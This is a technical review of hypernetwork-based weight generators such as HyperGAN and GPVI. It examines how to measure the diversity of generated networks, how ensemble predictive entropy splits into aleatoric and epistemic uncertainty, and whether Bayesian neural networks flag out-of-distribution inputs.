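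$$D_{KL}\big(P(x \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(x \mid \theta_G)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{P(x\mid\theta)}\big[\log P(x \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P(x\mid\theta)}\big[\log P(x \mid \theta_G)\big]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\theta_G$, so minimizing the divergence means minimizing the second term, which, with its minus sign, is the expected loss. But a single good network can make these two data distributions match.

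Suppose two weight settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, describe the data equally well, and the true distribution gives each a probability of one half. A generator that always outputs $\theta_1$ reproduces the data perfectly, so the divergence in the formula is zero. But the divergence from the generated weights to the true distribution of weights is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The divergence in the other direction is infinite because the generator never produces $\theta_2$.

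Deutsch and colleagues show what a comparison between distributions of weights would involve. They take a target distribution in which the probability of $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda \mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, so better networks are more probable, and the number $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The KL divergence from the generated weights to this target is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim r}[\mathcal{L}(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim r}[\log r(\theta)] + \log Z$$

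where $Z$ is a constant. The first term is the classification loss, which HyperGAN has. The second is minus the entropy of the generated weights, which HyperGAN lacks, and it is the term that prevents collapse.

Ratzlaff and Li also say that the variational bound makes the same comparison of data distributions in the opposite direction, and that it requires samples from the posterior. In Krueger and colleagues' derivation, the bound instead compares distributions of weights, and the samples come from the generator.

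### Pushing the networks apart

Two years later, Ratzlaff and Li worked with two other researchers on a generator whose objective is a KL divergence between distributions of weights. Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Particle Variational Inference via Estimation of Functional Gradients*, call the method GPVI. It builds on Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains a fixed set of $n$ networks together. SVGD moves each network $\theta_i$ in the direction

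$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(\theta_j \mid D) + \nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\Big]$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, is 1 when two networks have the same weights and falls towards 0 as their weights move apart. The first part of the sum moves networks towards weights with a higher posterior probability. The second, repulsive part pushes $\theta_i$ away from each nearby $\theta_j$. Without it, all the networks could gather at one peak of the posterior.

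SVGD cannot supply a new network after training, so GPVI trains a generator $f$ that can. It works out how the output of $f$ should change at each noise vector $z$, which is called a functional gradient, and then adjusts the generator's own weights to bring that change about. The desired change in $f(z)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[k(z', z)\,\nabla \log p(f(z') \mid D) + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z'}\right)^{-1}\nabla_{z'} k(z', z)\right]$$

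The kernel now compares noise vectors, which stay spread out even when the networks don't, so the method relies on the inverse derivative to detect collapse. In one dimension, if $f(z) = cz$, the repulsive part is proportional to $1/c$. When $c$ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the generated networks are ten times closer together and the push separating them is ten times stronger.

This inverse exists only if the generator has as many inputs as outputs, a requirement that was also a problem for Krueger and colleagues. GPVI meets it by adding the full noise vector to the output of a comparatively small network $g$, which takes only the first $k$ noise values as input, so $f(z) = g(z_1, \dots, z_k) + z$. For target networks with more than 60,000 weights, $k$ is less than 2% of the number of weights. A second network learns to approximate the product with the inverse, because calculating it directly would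 take too much computation.

As written, the formula also prevents complete collapse by itself. It adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight after the first $k$, and $g$ cannot cancel that noise because the noise is not one of its inputs. So some of the variety in GPVI's weights comes from the generator's design, and the repulsive part of the update shapes the rest.

Ratzlaff and colleagues tested GPVI on linear regression with three weights because they could calculate the posterior exactly. They measured the error in the covariance of the sampled weights, which describes how widely the weights spread and how they vary together. GPVI's error was 0.128, against 0.125 for SVGD and 0.158 for amortized SVGD, an earlier method that trains a generator by passing SVGD's updates straight through it. On a five-dimensional Gaussian, GPVI's error was 0.14 and amortized SVGD's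 was 0.37, though amortized SVGD's error varied a lot between runs. On a two-dimensional Gaussian, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

A deep ensemble of 100 members had an error of 1.0 in the linear regression test, by far the worst result. A deep ensemble has no term for spread in its objective either, so its variety comes from separate training runs ending in different basins of a deep network's loss landscape. The loss in linear regression has a single lowest point, so every member ends up with the same weights.

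### What the length of the weights can show

Ratzlaff and Li claim that HyperGAN's networks are much more varied than networks trained separately. They base this on the length of each layer's weight vector. For the first layer on MNIST, the lengths had a mean of 7.49 and a standard deviation of 1.59 across HyperGAN's samples, compared with a mean of 27.05 and a standard deviation of 0.31 across separately trained networks. The standard deviation was therefore 21% of the mean for HyperGAN and about 1% for separate training.

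But the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, so the standard deviation of their lengths is zero, even though they are at right angles. The problem gets worse with more weights. If we repeatedly filled a layer with $n$ independent Gaussian numbers, the standard deviation of the lengths would be only about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of their mean. The last column of this table gives that value for layers of the same size.

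| MNIST layer | Number of weights | HyperGAN | Separately trained networks | Unrelated random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 800 | 21% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Convolution 2 | 25,600 | 21% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Linear | 5,120 | 27% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The weight vectors of the separately trained networks vary in length about as much as those of unrelated layers, so their low percentages don't show that the networks are similar. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of such networks are almost at right angles to one another.

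This measure can also show variety among networks that make identical predictions. Suppose we take one trained network and, with probability one half, double the weights in its first layer and halve those in its second. With ReLU layers and no bias terms, both versions make the same predictions. But the first layer's length is either $\ell$ or $2\ell$, so its standard deviation is 33% of its mean, which is a higher percentage than for HyperGAN's samples.

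HyperGAN's target networks use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and the same rescaling works there. The layer shapes that Ratzlaff and Li list include no offsets. Without offsets, multiplying a whole layer by a positive number multiplies all ten scores by that number, which changes the prediction's confidence but not its top class. The lengths could therefore vary by 20% in every layer while the networks all agree on the label of each image.

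Results on CIFAR-10 make the measure look even less reliable. In the appendix to *HyperGAN*, the lengths for ten separately trained networks vary by 23% to 29% in the first four layers and by 5% in the last. Separate training is unlikely to produce some twenty times more variety on photographs than on digits. Most of these figures are also higher than HyperGAN's on MNIST. Ratzlaff and Li plot the same statistic for HyperGAN on CIFAR-10 during training, but they compare it only with versions that lack the mixer or the discriminator, so the plot doesn't show that HyperGAN's networks are more varied than separately trained ones.

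The ablations rely on this statistic too. When Ratzlaff and Li removed both the mixer and the discriminator, the lengths on MNIST varied much less. This shows that the generators varied the overall scale of their layers less. The networks may also have collapsed until they were nearly identical, but the drop in variation doesn't prove it, because the lengths of unrelated random weights would vary even less.

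### Removing the differences that don't matter

Deutsch and colleagues tried to measure the variety of weights without counting changes that don't affect the output. Their objective adds $\lambda$ times the classification loss to a penalty for low entropy, a combination that *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* had introduced in 2018. Before calculating the entropy, they convert each network to a standard form, so that networks that differ only in scale become the same point.

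The conversion works through the network layer by layer. It divides each filter's weights and offset by the number that makes their squares sum to the number of elements, then multiplies the matching weights in the next layer by the same number to keep the output unchanged. For example, a filter with weights 3 and 4 and no offset becomes 0.85 and 1.13, and the weights that receive its output are multiplied by 3.54. The last layer's weights keep their size because no later layer can compensate for a change of scale. Its offsets must sum to zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

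In this standard form, every layer except the last has a fixed length, so Ratzlaff and Li's measure would be zero for those layers, however much the networks differed.

The conversion doesn't deal with every symmetry. Deutsch and colleagues ignore the reordering of filters within a layer, for practical reasons. They argue that a continuous generator is less likely to exploit it, since it would have to move between separate arrangements. They are more concerned that a generator could vary some filters a great deal while the next layer gives their output very small weights, so the variation hardly affects the prediction. They suspected this after noticing that some filters varied far more than others.

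They also tested whether the generated networks were just one good network with noise added. If they were, a network halfway between two of them should also be good. Accuracy dropped along the straight line between two samples from their generator, but stayed high for Multiplicative Normalizing Flows. Symmetries can also make this test misleading. Krueger and colleagues trained their generator on the two-weight network $y = abx$, and it produced both $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$. These compute the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero.

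Passing this test did not make an ensemble more accurate. On MNIST, ensembles of 200 networks from Deutsch and colleagues' generator averaged 99.14% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for Multiplicative Normalizing Flows.

### Comparing predictions directly

A measure based on predictions avoids all these problems, because networks that compute the same function get the same score whatever their weights. Deutsch and colleagues propose two such measures, the entropy of the networks' outputs over a set of inputs and how much an ensemble improves on its individual members.

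The CIFAR-10 experiment used the second measure, with ten networks at a time. The target networks were LeNet, a small classifier with 69,656 weights, and ResNet-32, a deeper one with 466,906. The paper's text refers to the output-based version of the entropy term for this experiment.

| Target network | Source of the ten networks | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
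| LeNet | Ordinary training | 74.95% | 80.60% | 5.65 |
| LeNet | Generator without entropy term | 76.26% | 76.47% | 0.21 |
| LeNet | Generator with entropy term | 72.34% | 78.21% | 5.87 |
| ResNet-32 | Ordinary training | 91.03% | 94.96% | 3.93 |
| ResNet-32 | Generator without entropy term | 88.20% | 88.26% | 0.06 |
| ResNet-32 | Generator with entropy term | 83.61% | 90.37% | 6.76 |

Without the entropy term, voting adds almost no accuracy, which is strong evidence that the predictions themselves have collapsed. With the term, voting adds at least as much accuracy as it does under ordinary training, but the individual generated networks lose about four points with LeNet and nearly five with ResNet-32. The generated ensemble still beats a single carefully trained network with LeNet, which scored 77.36%, but falls short of the 93.57% that a single network scored with ResNet-32.

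In HyperGAN's own results on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 100 generated networks gained 1.39 points over a single one. This is more than the collapsed LeNet generator gained but much less than ordinary training or the generator with an entropy term did, even though HyperGAN combined ten times as many networks. The comparison is rough because the target networks differ and HyperGAN averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Still, it suggests that HyperGAN's networks have partly collapsed and that their predictions differ less than those of separately trained networks, whereas the lengths on MNIST seemed to show the opposite.

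Both kinds of gain were measured on ordinary test images, where good networks should mostly agree. The networks must disagree about unfamiliar images for their disagreement to serve as a warning, and variety in their weights is a poor predictor of whether they will. Bayes by Hypernet produced weight distributions with several peaks and complicated correlations, yet its predictions on notMNIST letters were less uncertain than those of Bayes by Backprop, which uses independent Gaussians. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore question whether richer weight distributions always lead to better results.

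## What does entropy across sampled networks measure?

HyperGAN's warning signal is a single number for each image. To calculate it, draw $N$ networks from the generator, run the image through each, and average their softmax probabilities class by class:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,k}$$

Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability that network $n$ gives to class $k$. The entropy of this average is the predictive entropy:

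$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For $K$ classes, it reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when all classes are equally likely, which is 0.69 nats for two classes and 2.30 for ten. In one test, Ratzlaff and Li train on only five of the CIFAR-10 classes, so the maximum entropy is 1.61 nats.

### Doubt within networks and disagreement between them

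An averaged prediction can be uncertain because each network is uncertain or because the networks disagree. The entropy splits exactly into these two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} D_{KL}(p_n \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first sum is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second is the mutual information, which measures how far the networks' predictions lie from their average. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much knowing the network's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. If all the networks make the same prediction, knowing which one we drew doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero.

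This table gives the split for two networks and two classes, in nats.

| Probability of class 1 from each network | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.7 | 0.431 | 0.333 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same predictive entropy for opposite reasons. In the third row, both networks predict class 1, but the mutual information is above zero because they differ in confidence.

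Researchers usually call the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty (due to chance) and the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty (due to a lack of knowledge). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from little data. More data would help only with the 20% estimate. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and co-authors with formalizing the entropy split in 2018, and Smith and Gal with popularizing it the same year.

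Ratzlaff and Li report only the total entropy, which does not distinguish an ambiguous digit from an unfamiliar object. Suppose every network gives a smudged digit a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9, so that its predictive entropy is 0.69 nats. If 80 of 100 networks give a letter a 100% chance of being a 4 and the other 20 give it a 100% chance of being a 9, the letter's entropy is 0.50 nats. Ranking by total entropy would therefore mark the digit as more suspicious than the letter, even though the networks disagree only about the letter. Ratzlaff and Li's examples include MNIST digits with high entropy, which they describe as generally ambiguous.

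The total entropy also doesn't explain why HyperGAN's entropy on letters is higher than that of other methods. Its networks may disagree more, or each may be less confident. If the generator had collapsed completely, the mutual information would be zero for every image.

### Averaging probabilities or adding scores

To measure accuracy, Ratzlaff and Li average probabilities. In their adversarial tests, they instead add up the networks' scores before the softmax, known as logits. As *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out, adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which softmax then rescales to add up to one:

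$$p^{\text{sum}}_k = \frac{\prod_n p_{n,k}}{\sum_j \prod_n p_{n,j}}$$

Suppose one network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9999 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.55, and its entropy is 0.688 nats, close to the maximum for two classes. Summing the logits multiplies the odds. The networks' odds for class 1 are 9,999 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1,111 to 1, which is a probability of 0.999 and an entropy of 0.007 nats. The more extreme network outweighs the other, so the entropy barely reflects their disagreement. If the networks are equally confident in opposite directions, as in the table's first row, their logits cancel and both methods give an entropy of 0.693 nats.

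Adding logits also makes a prediction more confident when the networks all agree. If ten networks each give class 1 a probability of 0.6, averaging their probabilities gives 0.6, with an entropy of 0.673 nats, while summing their logits gives 0.983, with an entropy of 0.086 nats. A sum of $N$ logits is their average divided by a temperature of $1/N$, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains that temperatures below 1 sharpen a prediction.

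Combining logits can still be a good way to choose a label. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares the methods on CREMA-D, a collection of video clips with sound. It uses ensembles of two to eight networks, each of which takes only the pictures or only the sound as input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging the raw probabilities gave the lowest. Adjusting each network's temperature before averaging the probabilities narrowed the gap. But accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, whereas entropy depends on all the probabilities.

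Ratzlaff and Li don't make clear which method produced their entropy curves for adversarial examples. They describe summing logits and then computing "the entropy within the predictive distribution of the ensemble", but don't say whether that distribution comes from the summed logits. They also mention high entropy among the softmax probabilities "for any individual class", which could mean how much the probability of a single class varies across networks.

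Another of their results suggests averaging rather than summing. For an attack that sees only the classifier's chosen label, they list values from 1.55 to 1.98, the highest for 1,000 networks. They don't name the quantity in the table, but if it is entropy, 1.98 nats is about what seven equally likely classes would give. Summed logits could hardly produce that with 1,000 networks, because a gap of 0.01 between two classes' average logits would grow to 10 in the sum, making one class 22,000 times as likely as the other. This is only indirect evidence about the main curves, which came from other attacks. If those curves use summed logits, ensembles of different sizes are not comparable, because each added network sharpens the prediction.

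### How the number of networks changes the result

Even with averaged probabilities, a small sample limits how much disagreement we can measure. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the bound

$$\text{mutual information} \leq \log \min(K, N)$$

Mutual information also measures how much information a predicted class gives about which network produced it, so with $N$ equally likely networks it can't exceed $\log N$ nats. On a ten-class task, the limit is 0.69 nats for two networks and 1.61 for five. Ten networks are enough to reach 2.30, the maximum for this task. The $\log N$ bound doesn't apply to predictive entropy, which can reach 2.30 nats with a single network if that network gives every class equal probability.

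Small samples also underestimate mutual information on average. Suppose half the networks a generator can produce are certain that an image is a 4, and the other half are certain that it is a 9. The true mutual information is 0.693 nats. Two randomly drawn networks agree half the time, so the average estimate from two networks is 0.347. It rises to 0.577 with five networks and 0.688 with 100. The average entropy of the individual networks is unbiased, so the estimate of predictive entropy is too low by the same amount.

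Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife. This correction recalculates the entropy with each network left out in turn, and uses the changes to estimate what a larger sample would give. It requires no further network runs, but it is unreliable for very small samples. In the example with two networks, the corrected estimate is 0 when they agree and 1.386 when they disagree. These average to the correct entropy, but 1.386 is twice the maximum for two classes.

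In practice, the number of networks often matters less than this example suggests. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) varied the size of an ensemble from 2 to 50 networks on tabular data and found the estimates fairly stable. On image tasks, they averaged the results over every possible group of five from ten predictions. The results were again similar, except in some especially noisy settings, such as training on 1% of the data. The bias is zero when all the networks agree and grows with their disagreement, so a stable average over ordinary test data is only limited evidence that the estimates will be stable on unfamiliar images.

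When networks are very confident, the two parts of the entropy also stop being independent. If five networks are each completely certain, their mutual information is either zero or at least 0.50 nats, which is its value when one network predicts a different class from the other four. For any value in between, at least one network must be less than certain, which adds to the average entropy. If four networks are certain of class 1 and the fifth gives it 90%, the predictive entropy is 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 is average entropy and 0.033 is mutual information. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two classes, no other five predictions with the same predictive entropy could have a larger share of mutual information, but this is still a conjecture for more classes.

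They think this constraint partly explains why measured disagreement shrinks as networks get larger and their predictions more confident. In their tests with networks of 4 to 41 million weights, mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy for the largest, even as accuracy improved. Using more networks weakens the constraint, which applies only when the average entropy is below $\log(2)/N$. This threshold is 0.139 nats for five networks and 0.007 for HyperGAN's usual 100.

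### The dispute over the split

Critics accept the arithmetic of the split but object to calling its parts aleatoric and epistemic. They especially object to treating mutual information as the uncertainty that more data would remove.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two labels cover too many different quantities. It defines reducible uncertainty as the current entropy minus the entropy that would remain after unlimited new data, so it depends on which data arrive and how the model learns from them. Mutual information only estimates that reduction, using the model's own predictions of future data, and the estimate can be wrong. If the two networks that both give 0.5 in the table were never trained on letters, their mutual information is still zero and the split classes all their uncertainty as aleatoric, even though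 a few labelled letters might remove it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the estimate on simple models trained on 1 to 1,000 examples, for which they could calculate the Bayesian update exactly. With few examples, mutual information could be far from the true long-run reduction in entropy, because the models predicted future data badly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also cites earlier results in which assuming that more data would remove all the entropy would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

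Even so, mutual information did better than predictive entropy in their experiments on choosing which examples to label next. They suggest that it is a better estimate of how much a model would learn about its parameters from the next label than of how unlimited data would change the model's predictions. HyperGAN needs only a score that is higher for unfamiliar images, and mutual information could provide one even if it doesn't measure reducible uncertainty correctly.

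Wimmer and colleagues had earlier questioned whether mutual information is a suitable measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes one such objection, that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. If we represent ignorance between two classes by networks whose probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mutual information is 0.193 nats. It reaches 0.693 nats when the networks split evenly between two certain answers. This is awkward for a measure of ignorance but reasonable for a measure of disagreement, since networks that are certain of opposite answers disagree more. *An Isotropic Approach* uses a split based on the variance of each class's probability, which it says avoids these problems.

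*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that epistemic uncertainty should not be defined as reducible uncertainty, because some epistemic uncertainty about a prediction can be irreducible. For example, training a digit classifier on more handwritten digits may not reduce its uncertainty about letters.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the split by deriving it from a choice of loss. Let $p^*$ be the true probabilities of the classes. If we draw classes from the networks' averaged prediction and score $p^*$ by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them, the expected loss is

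$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \log p^*_k = D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p^*) + \text{mutual information} + \text{average entropy}$$

Different losses give different measures, so Alamri and colleagues see rival definitions of uncertainty as results of different modelling choices and think the definitions need no separate axioms. They also cite a 2026 defence of the distinction by Sale and co-authors, who attribute its problems to current mathematical frameworks.

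The extra term, which they call bias, measures how far the averaged prediction is from the truth. If every network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.01, the average entropy is 0.056 nats and the mutual information is zero, but the bias is 4.50 nats. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. According to Alamri and colleagues, this is because the three count bias, which those methods miss, as part of epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues regard bias as an external check on the model, so they expect uncertainty measures to miss it. Nobody can calculate the bias for a new image without knowing $p^*$.

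Reporting mutual information separately might not help HyperGAN detect unfamiliar inputs either. Christensen and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without the last three classes, then tried to detect images from those classes. The average entropy of the individual networks often worked better than mutual information, which in theory should be the better signal. Each network's predictions were apparently less certain on the missing classes, whether or not the networks disagreed. Predictive entropy includes this individual uncertainty, which a score based only on disagreement would discard.

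## Why should entropy be high on unfamiliar inputs, and when does the argument fail?

Training pushes every sampled network to label the training images correctly, so the networks agree on those images. The loss does not constrain their outputs on very different images, so they will give different answers there. Averaging those answers produces a spread-out prediction with high entropy.

The argument's weak point is the inference that networks will disagree about letters because nothing forces them to agree. A collapsed generator produces nearly identical networks, which agree about letters without being forced to. Even varied networks must agree well beyond the training data to be useful, and they label new test digits alike because they have learned similar functions. For entropy to identify unfamiliar inputs, the networks would have to agree on every new digit but disagree on letters,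 and the classification loss contains no information about where agreement should end.

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$. Once the data rule out $h$, the posterior puts all its probability on $g$, so its samples agree everywhere, even at inputs far from the data. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but that alone doesn't guarantee that those that fit the data will differ on unfamiliar inputs.

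### A weight that the data cannot determine

Take a model with two inputs and two weights:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

If $x_2 = 0$ in every training example, the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$. At the unfamiliar input $(0, c)$, the prediction is $c\,w_2$, and its variance across sampled models is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(0,c)] = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_2)$$

So the disagreement at this input depends entirely on the spread of a weight that the data cannot determine.

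With exact Bayesian inference, that spread comes from the prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a weight has no effect on the training predictions and is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior equals its prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1, predictions at $c = 10$ therefore have a standard deviation of 10. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead shrinks $w_2$ towards zero in every network, so separately trained networks agree at $(0, c)$. Without the penalty, $w_2$ stays at its random starting value.

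A generator trained only on the task loss has no rule for the spread of a weight that doesn't affect the loss. Suppose the loss depends on $w_1$ but not on $w_2$, and the generator's last layer computes $w_2 = v \cdot h(z)$, where $h(z)$ is the output of its hidden units. The slope of the loss with respect to $v$ is zero, so $v$ keeps its starting values. The hidden units do change, because they also help produce $w_1$. The final spread of $w_2$ thus depends on the generator's initialization and on side effects of learning $w_1$. HyperGAN's discriminator can keep the layer codes varied, but it doesn't set a scale for the weights. Bayes by Hypernet does, because it penalizes distance from the prior. Since the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, the best solution under that penalty gives $w_2$ the prior's spread.

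The scale matters just as much for a classifier. Suppose $f$ is the score of a two-class classifier, and $w_1 x_1 = 4$ at some unfamiliar input. That term alone would give class 1 a probability of 98%. If $x_2 = 10$ and $w_2$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the averaged probability falls to about 65%, with an entropy of 0.65 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls only to 97%, with an entropy of 0.13 nats. The two sets of models fit the training data equally well.

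In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every digit, so the first-layer weights attached to them in a fully connected network have no effect during training. HyperGAN's filters slide across the image, so none of their weights is attached only to a corner pixel. But Izmailov and colleagues extend the result to any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training patches. When they sampled the weights of a convolutional network, the samples varied almost exactly as much as under the prior along directions in which the patches hardly vary.

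### Two small tests

Ratzlaff and Li tested HyperGAN's uncertainty on a regression problem with 20 training points, drawn from the curve $y = x^3$ between −4 and 4 with noise of standard deviation 3. The target network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They plotted the average prediction, with a band of ±3 standard deviations, for ensembles of 10 and 100 sampled networks. They report that HyperGAN learned the curve and that the larger ensemble improved the uncertainty estimates where training points were few.

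The evidence is a pair of plots, with no numerical score and no exact posterior for comparison. Sampling more networks gives a steadier estimate of the width of the generator's distribution but doesn't make the distribution wider. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with 10 networks and 7% with 100. Some widening in the spread of predictions is almost automatic beyond the data. A one-dimensional ReLU network with one hidden layer becomes a straight line past its last bend, so the predictions of any two networks with different slopes eventually move steadily apart.

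Ratzlaff and colleagues later tested GPVI, their generator with a term that pushes networks apart, on a four-class problem. The 100 training points lay in tight clusters around (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The researchers sampled small ReLU networks by several methods and mapped the standard deviation of the predictions over a square from −10 to 10 in each direction. One method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights like a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. Given enough steps, its samples follow the true posterior, so researchers often use it as the reference, though it is too slow for large networks.

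Deep ensembles were confident in much of the empty space. GPVI and SVGD, the method GPVI builds on, were more uncertain far from the clusters than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was. Ratzlaff and colleagues count this as a success, because they expect an ideal method to be certain only near the data. They had some reason to doubt Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference, because its covariance error in their linear regression test was 0.181, well above GPVI's. With limited computing time, it may not have reached the true posterior in the four-class problem either.

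But they also concede that they can't tell whether the true posterior looks like their ideal picture. In a separate one-dimensional regression test, they treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as correct and criticize amortized SVGD for being too uncertain where data are sparse. They count extra uncertainty as an error in this test but as an advantage in the other. Some of GPVI's extra uncertainty may also come from the independent noise it adds by design to most weights, although SVGD adds no such noise and was even more uncertain.

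### What exact inference gives

To find out what correct inference would do, D'Angelo and Henning (*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, 2021) study infinitely wide networks, for which they can calculate the posterior exactly. The earlier workshop paper by Henning and colleagues uses the same method.

Each unit adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before. If the weights are random and independent, and their variance shrinks in proportion to the width, this sum becomes Gaussian as the width grows. The whole network then becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and its form depends on the network's architecture. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior variance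 at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

The first term is the variance before seeing any data. The sum is the reduction due to the training inputs $x_i$, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the positions of all the inputs.

A common choice outside neural networks is the RBF kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

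The RBF kernel has a prior variance of 1 everywhere, and its covariance fades with distance on a scale set by $l$. Training points therefore reduce uncertainty only in their own neighbourhood. D'Angelo and Henning describe the remaining uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which is what detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. For the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the prior variance grows with distance from the origin, and the covariance depends on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them, so it does not fade with the distance between inputs as the RBF kernel's does.

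The experiments in both papers use two clusters of data, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). This table applies the formulas to a simplified version with one training point at each centre. The noise variance is 0.02, $l = 1$, and the ReLU network has one hidden layer.

| Input | Posterior variance, RBF kernel | Posterior variance, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a training point | 0.02 | 0.02 |
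| (0, 0), midway between the points | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| (2, −2), off to the side | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| (6, 6), beyond a training point | 1.00 | 2.83 |

With the RBF kernel, all three unfamiliar inputs have the maximum variance. With the ReLU network, the variance midway between the points is about an eighth of the variance at (6, 6), though no training data lie near either. The network partly interpolates across the gap, and the posterior assigns fairly low uncertainty to the result.

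D'Angelo and Henning then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of finite width, and found that even moderately wide ones had much the same pattern of uncertainty as infinitely wide ones. When the training points lay on two concentric rings, ReLU networks had low uncertainty at the centre and in the gap between the rings, where there were no data. D'Angelo and Henning also treated the two-cluster problem as classification, for which they could no longer calculate an exact posterior, and again found low disagreement in regions without data.

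The four-class problem also used ReLU networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may have been less uncertain in the corners because the true posterior is less uncertain there. If so, the extra uncertainty from GPVI and SVGD would be an approximation error that happens to help detection. So high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that a method approximates the posterior well, and D'Angelo and Henning warn against using detection benchmarks for that purpose. The same caution applies to HyperGAN's high entropy on letters.

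### The prior decides

The architecture and the prior over weights define a prior over functions, which determines how the posterior behaves where there are no data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network to the same one-dimensional data with two priors, one with weight variance inversely proportional to the network's width and one without this scaling. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly. This is the problem with $w_2$ on a larger scale.

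One remedy is to choose a network whose functions behave as they would under an RBF kernel. An infinitely wide network with cosine activations comes close, as does a network whose units respond only near a learned centre. In the small experiments, both gave high uncertainty in most of the space around the data, but the second network's uncertainty fell again far from the origin.

Good behaviour in two dimensions did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to tell two digits apart, then tested whether uncertainty could separate those digits from other images. With the RBF kernel at $l = 5$, the AUC was 89% against the other eight digits and 98% against pictures of clothing. With the ReLU kernel, it was 88% and 99.5%. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some pictures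 of clothing were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no value of $l$ could separate all the clothing from all the test digits.

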